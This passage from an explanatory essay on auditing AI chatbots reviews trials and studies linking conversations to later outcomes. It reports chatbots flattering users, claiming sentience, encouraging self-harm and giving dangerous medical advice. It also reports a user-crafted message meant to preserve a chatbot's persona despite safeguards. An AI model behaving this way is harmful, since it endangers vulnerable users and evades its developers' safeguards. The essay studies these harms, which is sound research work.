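Some of the control group's reports were probably true, because the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, and trying a new board game takes little effort. But nobody checked what participants had done, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. The reported rate therefore mixes people who followed the advice with people who only claimed to:

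Reported rate = true rate + (1 − true rate) × share of non-followers who claim to have followed

Solving for the true rate shows how much the result depends on false claims:

| Share of non-followers who claim to have followed | True rate, personal advice | True rate, hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 65.1% | 42.1% |
| 59.5% | 39.8% | 0% |

The last row assumes that nobody in the control group followed any advice. If people who didn't follow advice made false claims equally often in both groups, the true rate for personal advice is between 40% and 76%, a narrower range than the 20% to 75% in the invented example of a million health answers.

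However, the expected-harm formula uses the share of people who act on an answer when it is wrong, while the trial measured how many followed advice that was mostly harmless. The share could be lower for wrong answers if users notice bad advice and ignore it, or the same if they can't tell the difference.

The trial offers little evidence that people become more cautious when more is at stake. An AI grader rated each conversation's main piece of advice on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. More than 60% of participants reported following advice even when these ratings were high. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

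The text of a conversation only weakly predicted who would follow the advice. Participants were more likely to report following it if the chatbot had made more suggestions. Flattery was also associated with higher rates of following advice, although this came from an exploratory analysis. A combined measure of how many messages, questions and objections the user wrote had no clear relationship with following the advice, so an auditor could be wrong to assume that people who argue with a chatbot won't act on its advice. Participants' stated intentions straight after the chat were a strong predictor, but transcripts don't normally include them.

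Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the reported rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Commercial chatbots that remember months of conversations may have a larger effect, as Luettgau and colleagues point out.

### Harmless advice without lasting benefit

People who followed the advice ended up no better off than people who chatted about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice groups' well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared.

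People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they had not, but the same was true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. An auditor therefore can't conclude from this difference alone that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

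The rate of harmful replies was low, but the follow-up found no measurable benefit. The researchers had trained the grader to detect harm, not usefulness, so this isn't a failure of the grader. Still, a company that reported only the 0.09% would give readers a better impression of the advice than the follow-up supports.

The trial also can't show whether the conversations were better than no conversation, because the control group talked to the same chatbot. It covered one short conversation per person, mostly about modest problems, whereas the most worrying reports about chatbots involve vulnerable people who talk to them for weeks.

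### Correct answers that people did not use

Even a correct answer may not help if the user overlooks it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

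Doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers could therefore measure how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
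| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group at roughly 45%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while chatbot users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss happened because participants told the chatbot too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Someone who knows little medicine can't tell which symptoms matter, and a doctor would have asked about them.

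The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was rightly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. They therefore did little better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

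An auditor would have seen little of this second loss, because participants gave their final answers in a separate form. A grader that checked whether the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition would have passed about two-thirds of the conversations, but at most about half of those could have ended with the participant naming one. A stricter rubric might give the chatbot credit for making clear which condition was most likely and why. Only a test with people could show whether they would then choose better.

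### Tests that left people out

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions from the MedQA dataset. The models usually scored above the 60% needed to pass. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did.

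The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. If the simulated patients had behaved like real ones, a scenario in which real people did 10 percentage points better would also have been about 10 points better in the simulation, for a regression slope of about 1. The slopes were only 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing what to do and close to zero for naming conditions.

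The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Real people describe the same symptoms in different ways and draw different conclusions from the same reply. Auditors who simulate what users will do, including those who show raters simulated consequences, should therefore check the simulation against real users first.

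The study is a limited test of outcomes because the participants weren't ill. It measured what they decided on a form a few minutes later, and a person with real chest pain might read the replies more carefully. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones probably have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it caused little of the loss. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would narrow the gap between the models' knowledge and the users' answers.

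### Fewer clinical errors at clinics in Nairobi

Health professionals may be better able to use a correct answer. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has given some of its staff a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree.

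Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit to ask how they were.

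| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | About 35% | About 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | About 57% | About 49% |
| Patients not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Reviewers found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better (bottom row). Many of the complaints people bring to a clinic clear up within a week whether or not the treatment was right. For example, prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic is an error, but most people who take one still recover.

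The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% was small enough to be due to chance. The tool may still have affected patients, because the study was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 24,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The study had outcomes for fewer than 8,000 per group, partly because about 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

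Korom and colleagues also made one direct comparison between reviewers' grades and what individual patients did next. Of the patients whose medicines reviewers judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. The likely reason the first group appeared to do better is that patients who expect medicine are satisfied when they get some, whether or not they need it. A patient who doesn't come back may therefore be cured, or may be satisfied with the wrong medicine. The comparison is weak evidence because the researchers thought of it only after seeing the data, but it is a reason not to treat every later event as a measure of quality.

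### AI graders saw a larger improvement

The same study offers a rare chance to see what AI graders would have concluded about an intervention that doctors had also assessed. GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the notes with the same instructions as the doctors:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Doctors | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
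| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

GPT-4.1's grades showed a reduction in treatment errors about 70% larger than the doctors' grades did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had revised their notes in response to an OpenAI model. GPT-4.1, which is also made by OpenAI, might grade those notes more favorably even where the care had not improved as much. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look more thorough.

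The doctors' figures could also be too low, because random rating mistakes make two groups look more alike than they are. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Both AI graders agreed with the doctors about history-taking errors slightly better than the doctors agreed with each other, so agreeing with experts this well did not guarantee the same estimate of the improvement.

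OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The doctors did not know which visits had used AI, so OpenAI's involvement is less likely to have biased their ratings.

### The trial designed around patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an almost identical version of AI Consult at Penda, this time with a patient outcome as the main measure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomized trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

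The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with about 1% of them. A panel of Kenyan family doctors, who did not know whether the clinical officer had used AI, then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying.

| | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio after adjustment |
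|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a result with and without AI, and 1 means no difference. The panel's ratings of 2,000 visits clearly favoured the AI group. The result for treatment failure was inconclusive because its interval includes both a large benefit and a slight disadvantage.

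The raw rate of treatment failure was higher with AI, but the adjusted odds were lower. The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and clinical officer. The share of AI patients varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 1,088 AI patients and 401 others, while another had 90 AI patients and 585 others. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI patients for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. But the result deserves extra caution because its direction changed after adjustment.

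Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few changes in medicine work that well, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Deaths and hospital stays were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without. Reliably detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

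Clinicians also used the advice selectively, so high grades for it are weak evidence of how much of it reached patients. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

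Some benefits might not appear within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, which she says she would have missed without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If the child had gone home undiagnosed, they might have had no problems in the next 14 days, and a trial like this one would have counted no treatment failure.

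### Supportive replies and loneliness

Good grades are even harder to connect to good outcomes when people use a chatbot for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, run for MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation topic. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot.

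AI graders, some of them developed for a companion study led by Jason Phang at OpenAI, labelled the messages. The table compares one of these labels with the questionnaire results at the end, adjusted for how people had started and how long they used the chatbot each day:

| | Text | Engaging voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled empathetic | 47.4% | 42.7% | 28.5% |
| Loneliness compared with text (scale of 1–4) | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |
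| Emotional dependence compared with text (scale of 1–5) | – | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The text version also reminded people more often to look after themselves and value their relationships, and it rarely ignored their boundaries. An auditor grading the transcripts would have ranked it first, but its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than users of either voice version.

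This result undermines the assumption that a higher score for supportive language means users will be better off, but it is not good evidence that empathy harms people. The differences are very small, and text and voice differ in many ways besides empathy. A grader that reads a transcript can't hear a warm tone, so it may have underrated the engaging voice. People also revealed more about themselves in text, which could have prompted more sympathetic replies.

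The voices' advantage also faded among people who used them for longer. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use than text was. Across all versions, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may choose to talk more.

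Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues can't attribute this to ChatGPT because everyone in the trial used it, and holidays or the season could have had the same effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids this problem by assigning some people to chat with Replika and others to play word games. This kind of comparison can show whether using the chatbot made a difference, but showing which replies were responsible also requires graded conversations.

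### The comparison still missing

Good grades seem to predict good results best when a trained person can use the advice immediately and experts can also grade the resulting decision. At Penda, the warnings were mostly sound, and the notes had fewer errors. In the symptom scenarios, members of the public gained nothing from using models that could produce the right answers. For personal advice and companionship, where the outcome is how someone feels weeks later, the trials give no reason to expect that better grades predict better outcomes.

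However, most of this evidence compares whole groups. It shows that patients in one group had better-rated care and similar recoveries, but not whether the patients who received the worst care fared worse. Suppose a chatbot's new version spares 1% of its users a dangerous answer, and half of those people avoid an injury as a result. Those answers were extremely harmful, but the injury rate across all users falls by only half a percentage point, a difference most of these trials would have missed.

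Researchers can safely study part of the problem by giving people wrong answers to test questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each worked through 16 skin-disease questions with a model that got some of them wrong, which the invitation had not warned them about. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers. Such a test can estimate how often people accept a wrong answer, which the British trial could not, but no patient's health depends on what the doctors answer.

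Researchers would have to follow individuals after unfiltered conversations to find out whether bad grades predict harm. Suppose 5% of people fare badly after a well-graded answer and 10% of similar people do after a badly graded one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 430 people in each group. If potentially harmful replies reached 0.96% of people, as they would have in the British trial without its filter, researchers would have to grade the conversations of about 45,000 people to find 430 who received one. That is almost 20 times as many people as took part in the trial. Only 860 would need following up, but researchers would also have to know how ill or distressed each of them was before the conversation.

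## Ways of linking conversations to later outcomes

Outcome linkage means joining a conversation to later information about the same person. An auditor can start from conversations and look forward, or start from people who came to harm and look back. Each route misses different people:

| Route | What the auditor joins | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | A conversation and the user's own account some days later | People who don't reply |
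| Panel | Many conversations and repeated surveys | People who refuse to join or drop out |
| Donated logs | Old conversations and a report of harm | Unharmed people, and harmed people who don't come forward |
| Records first | A medical note, complaint or lawsuit and any mention of a chatbot in it | People whose chatbot use nobody wrote down |
| Register match | Conversations and official records | People whose harm never reached an official record |

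### Asking users a few days later

The simplest method is for the chatbot to ask the user later. Three days after telling the woman with the sore calf to rest, it could ask whether she had rested, how her leg was, and what she would have done without its advice. Her answers would help establish whether she followed the advice, whether it harmed her, and what would have happened without it, which are usually unclear from a transcript.

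The answers would not be fully reliable. She would be guessing at what she would have done otherwise, and people misreport even their actual behavior, as the control group in the British advice trial probably did. Asking her could also change the outcome, because she might see a doctor after being reminded about her leg.

A larger problem is that harmed people may be more or less likely to reply than others. Suppose a chatbot sends the question to 10,000 people, 100 of whom were harmed:

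| | Harmed people reply less | Everyone replies equally | Harmed people reply more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from unharmed people | 2,970 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Replies from harmed people | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Harm rate among replies | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The true rate is 1% and the overall response rate is about 30% in every column, so the auditor can't tell from the response rate which column applies. Persistent follow-up is the main protection, and Penda Health's later trial lost touch with far fewer patients than its first study did.

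### A panel with a year between surveys

A panel is a group of people who agree in advance to share their chats and answer surveys over months. It can show slow changes, and it records how people were doing before the conversations the auditor wants to study.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. The researchers recruited 1,182 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a year later, 439 of them (37%) completed a second survey. The study used questionnaires but not chats, and an auditor's panel would need both, but it shows how hard it is to keep people in a panel.

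Most of the people who dropped out had left Prolific. By the second survey, 59.5% of the original participants, or about 704 people, were no longer active on the site. Of the 478 or so who remained, about 92% took part again. An auditor who had participants' phone numbers might therefore have kept many more of them in the study.

The people who returned differed from the original group. People whose chatbot use at the start was one standard deviation (a common unit for how widely people differ) more intensive had 37% lower odds of returning, and those whose well-being was one standard deviation higher had 27% lower odds. The second survey therefore underrepresented heavy users and happy people, both of whom matter to a study of whether heavy use makes people unhappy.

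Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a method named after the economist James Heckman:

1. Predict each person's chance of returning from their first survey and the number of Prolific tasks they had completed.
2. Convert that chance into a number called the inverse Mills ratio.
3. Include this number in the model that relates chatbot use to well-being.

Inverse Mills ratio = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the predicted chance of returning, read off a bell curve, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. A person who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had some reason that the survey didn't record. If such people also have lower well-being than the rest of the model predicts, the unrecorded reasons are probably related to well-being, and the model corrects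 for them.

The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is unrelated to their well-being. The number of completed Prolific tasks seems to serve this purpose here, since each additional standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of returning. But people who complete hundreds of online tasks may also spend more time alone at home, in which case the correction could introduce a new error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from unobserved factors. It also can't recover what happened to someone who left the panel because they were in hospital.

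People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect link was very small, with a difference of one standard deviation in intensity of use going with a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The surveys can't establish which came first, because chatbot use, time with others and later well-being were all measured in the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot.

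A panel that also collected chats could show which replies came before a decline. But people who know that researchers will read their chats may hold back the most sensitive ones, such as conversations about suicide.

### Logs donated by people who report harm

When people who believe a chatbot harmed them donate their logs, researchers get both the conversations and an account of how things turned out. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 such people. Some had responded to an advertised survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed events described in the logs.

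The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them. The model agreed moderately well with the human majority (kappa 0.57). Because suicidal and violent messages are sensitive, two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as either. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones.

In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

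A sample of single conversations would miss some of the process. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept refining it, and the chatbot eventually claimed that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". An auditor who drew one of those conversations at random would have seen a strange opening message without knowing where it came from.

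Donated logs can also be used to build tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 589 conversation histories from 18 harmed users and measures how current chatbots continue them. It finds that the chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

Donated logs can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. That rate is the number of harmed users divided by the number of all users, and the 19 logs come from an unknown fraction of the harmed users. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all the remaining logs were certain to show them. People who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to report harm, so the donated logs probably leave out some of the worst cases.

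Nor can the logs show which behaviours are dangerous. Moore and colleagues found flattery and similar behaviour in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages, but ordinary users may receive just as much of it. Suppose 80% of harmed users had received heavy flattery:

| Share of unharmed users who received heavy flattery | Odds of harm with flattery compared with without |
|---|---|
| 80% | The same |
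| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 20% | 16 times as high |

The donated logs include the 80% but no data for the left-hand column. For the same reason, GPT-4o's 81% share of the chats doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models. It may have been the model most people used at the time.

Researchers could fill in the left-hand column by collecting logs from similar people who weren't harmed. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It would show which behaviours are more common in harmful conversations, but it wouldn't give the rate of harm unless the researchers knew what fraction of each group they had recruited.

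### Starting from medical records

Researchers can search records of harm for signs that a chatbot was involved, rather than wait for people to come forward. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of nearly 54,000 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use may have had harmful consequences for 38 patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions.

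A search like this can find people who would never have volunteered for a study, and doctors' notes describe their condition better than a chat does. But the notes rarely contain the conversation. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention using a chatbot may not tell their doctor what they typed. An auditor would still need the transcripts to judge whether the replies were bad.

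Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which coincidentally equals OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 54,000 Danish patients include people who never used a chatbot, and the 38 leave out anyone whose chatbot use no doctor recorded. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks there are far more cases than it found. But some of the 38 might have got worse even without a chatbot, so the figure isn't a reliable minimum for harm that chatbots caused.

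The number of notes about harmful chatbot use rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. If doctors asked every patient about chatbots, researchers would at least know how many patients used them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, recommends that clinicians consider asking which models patients use, how often and for what purpose.

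OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further than the Danish findings and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and suicides. Aarhus University mentions suicidal thoughts but no suicides, and stresses that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

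Researchers can also start with lawsuits. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. A court case can link the chat log to the outcome in unusual detail because each side has reasons to examine both. But lawyers choose cases with serious damage and strong evidence, so researchers can learn even less about the typical user from lawsuits than from medical records.

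### Matching conversations to registers

In a register match, an auditor takes a large set of conversations and looks up what happened to the same people in official records, such as hospital admissions, deaths or earnings, so nobody has to answer a survey. If the woman with the sore calf went to hospital, the auditor could find that out even if she never opened the chatbot again. Earlier entries in the register would also show whether she had already been ill.

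Nobody appears to have published a completed study matching individual chatbot conversations to a health or employment register. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, hope to find early warning signs of mental-health crises by analysing chat logs alongside clinical data, which would be a step towards such a match.

Linking conversations to registers can make a good answer look harmful. Suppose 200 people with undiagnosed blood clots ask two chatbots about a sore calf, 100 each. The first tells them to see a doctor, and hospitals diagnose 90 clots. The second tells them to rest, and hospitals diagnose only 30, because the other 70 people recover or die at home. Matching the conversations to hospital diagnoses would associate the better advice with three times as many clots. An auditor should therefore choose outcomes that good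 advice prevents, such as deaths from clots, rather than outcomes that it leads doctors to detect.

Similarly, an employment register could show that someone left their job a month after asking for career advice and now earns less, but not whether they had wanted to work fewer hours.

### Why a link doesn't show cause

Even a perfect match for every user would not show that the chatbot caused what followed. People in trouble may both ask a chatbot for help more often and fare worse. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people are in a mental-health crisis, and that chatbots have no effect on anyone:

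| | Asked a chatbot about their mental health | Later in hospital | Did not ask | Later in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Not in crisis | 900 | 9 (1%) | 8,100 | 81 (1%) |
| Total | 1,500 | 69 (4.6%) | 8,500 | 121 (1.4%) |

People who asked the chatbot were over three times as likely to end up in hospital as people who didn't, although the chatbot harmed nobody. Within each of the first two rows, the two groups were equally likely to end up in hospital.

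An auditor who knew who was in crisis could avoid the mistake by comparing those people with others in crisis. A panel's first survey or earlier entries in a health register would identify some of them, but neither would include a divorce that began last week. Comparing people with themselves before they started using a chatbot removes differences between people that stay constant, such as a long-standing illness. It doesn't help if a crisis both made them ill and led them to start chatting.

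Causes can be just as hard to identify in individual cases. In the case report on substance-induced psychosis, a chatbot had corroborated the patient's delusions, but the psychosis was also linked to drug use. The doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

### Changing the assistant at random

The most reliable way to test whether an assistant's behavior affects outcomes is to change it for some randomly chosen users and compare their outcomes with those of other users. For example, a company could have its chatbot ask about heart disease before answering questions about chest pain, but only for a random half of the people who ask. People in crisis would be about equally common in both halves, so they could not explain a consistent difference in outcomes. The comparison has to include everyone in each half, even those who ignored the chatbot's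 question, because people who answer it may be more careful in general.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on their social health, loneliness or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. Unlike the comparison with word games, this finding is only a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

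A trial with 183 people also can't say anything about rare harms. Suppose one version of an assistant seriously harms 1 person in 10,000 and another harms 2. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, 0.0001 and 0.0002. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is:

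1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
2. 0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998 = 0.00029995
3. (0.0002 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000001
4. n = 7.84 × 0.00029995 ÷ 0.00000001, or about 235,000

With 235,000 people in each group, the trial would find about 24 harmed people in one and 47 in the other. With a tenth as many people, it would find about two and five, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number needed depends strongly on how rare the harm is and how much it changes:

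| Harmed per 10,000 people | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 100 rising to 200 | 2,300 |
| 10 rising to 20 | 23,500 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 235,000 |
| 1 rising to 1.5 | 784,000 |
| 1 rising to 1.1 | 16.5 million |

The last row could easily arise if a company ran the trial on all its users. If everyone started with the same risk and a change doubled it for just the tenth of users who asked about chest pain, the overall rate would rise only from 1 to 1.1. The company should therefore enroll people only when they ask a relevant question, before the two versions reply differently.

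Large AI companies could find enough participants quickly. Two groups of 235,000 would be about 1% of the people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT health questions in a day. Finding out what happened to them would be much harder. If only 37% answered a survey, as in the Character.AI study, the trial would need about 630,000 people per group to get enough replies, and those who replied might still be unrepresentative. Matching participants to a register would avoid most of the loss from people not replying.

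In such a trial, a company also can't ethically give people a version it believes is more dangerous, but it can compare its current version with one it hopes is safer. It could also study a more common event that tends to precede serious harm, such as delaying a visit to a doctor. That would require fewer participants, but the company would have to show that fewer delays lead to fewer injuries.

### Monitoring use and incidents together

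Most of these routes depend on information held by different organisations. AI companies have the conversations, hospitals have the diagnoses, and regulators or journalists receive the complaints. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should combine data on which businesses build AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

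The strongest argument for linking conversations to later outcomes is that a count of incidents means little without a measure of use. Suppose reports of harm from health advice rise from 50 to 100 in a year, while the number of people asking for it grows from 10 million to 40 million. The rate of reports has halved, from 5 per million people to 2.5, but a regulator with only the incident reports would think the advice had become more dangerous.

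Stein and colleagues point to other industries where monitoring has helped. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations to a drug's effects across the population, and can add a warning label or withdraw the drug. Investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective action. Drugs are easier to monitor than chatbots in one respect, because a prescription records what the patient was meant to take, while a chatbot can give every user a different answer.

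AI monitoring is still far from this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, describes an immature system for sharing information, in which each incident database uses its own criteria. One workshop participant said these databases depend heavily on news coverage. A company that develops a model may not know how people use it in another company's product. The report supports much of Stein and colleagues' diagnosis, but it isn't fully independent, since Stein was one of its external reviewers.

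Companies also change their chatbots without notice, so it is hard to know which version to link to a later outcome. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the same developer version of a ChatGPT model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine whether Character.AI had changed during their study. A joint monitoring system would need companies to record which version each person used and when.

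There are serious objections to joint monitoring:

- **Privacy.** Users expect their chats to be private. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work noting that companies may not legally be able to share logs containing personal data without consent, and may have promised business customers not to.
- **Cost and independence.** Someone has to pay, and monitoring paid for by the industry can be poor.
- **Misuse.** Detailed reports of how people abused a system could teach others to do the same.
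- **Commercial secrecy.** Figures on who uses AI for what would help competitors, but full confidentiality can put a regulator's duty to protect companies' secrets in conflict with public safety.
- **Perverse incentives.** A company that has to report every misuse it detects may look less hard for it.
- **Gaps in coverage.** People can run downloadable models on their own computers, where no company keeps a log.

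Several of these objections are weaker for totals than for individual chats. A company could report how many people asked for health advice each month without revealing what anyone typed, which would be enough to turn incident counts into rough rates. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised cases of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases where nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would provide some of the comparison that their own 19 logs lacked, but sharing them would pose a greater risk to privacy than reporting totals.

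Stein and colleagues also suggest that researchers could infer causes by combining data on use and effects, for example by comparing AI use and economic outcomes between regions. Combining the data isn't enough, because regions where people use AI more may also be younger, richer or more urban, and a regional figure doesn't show whether the people who used AI were the ones whose circumstances changed. But joint monitoring would make random comparisons much easier. If a company gave a safety change to a random half of its users first and recorded who had received it, a regulator could count the incidents in each half.

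## How much more privacy intrusion linkage needs

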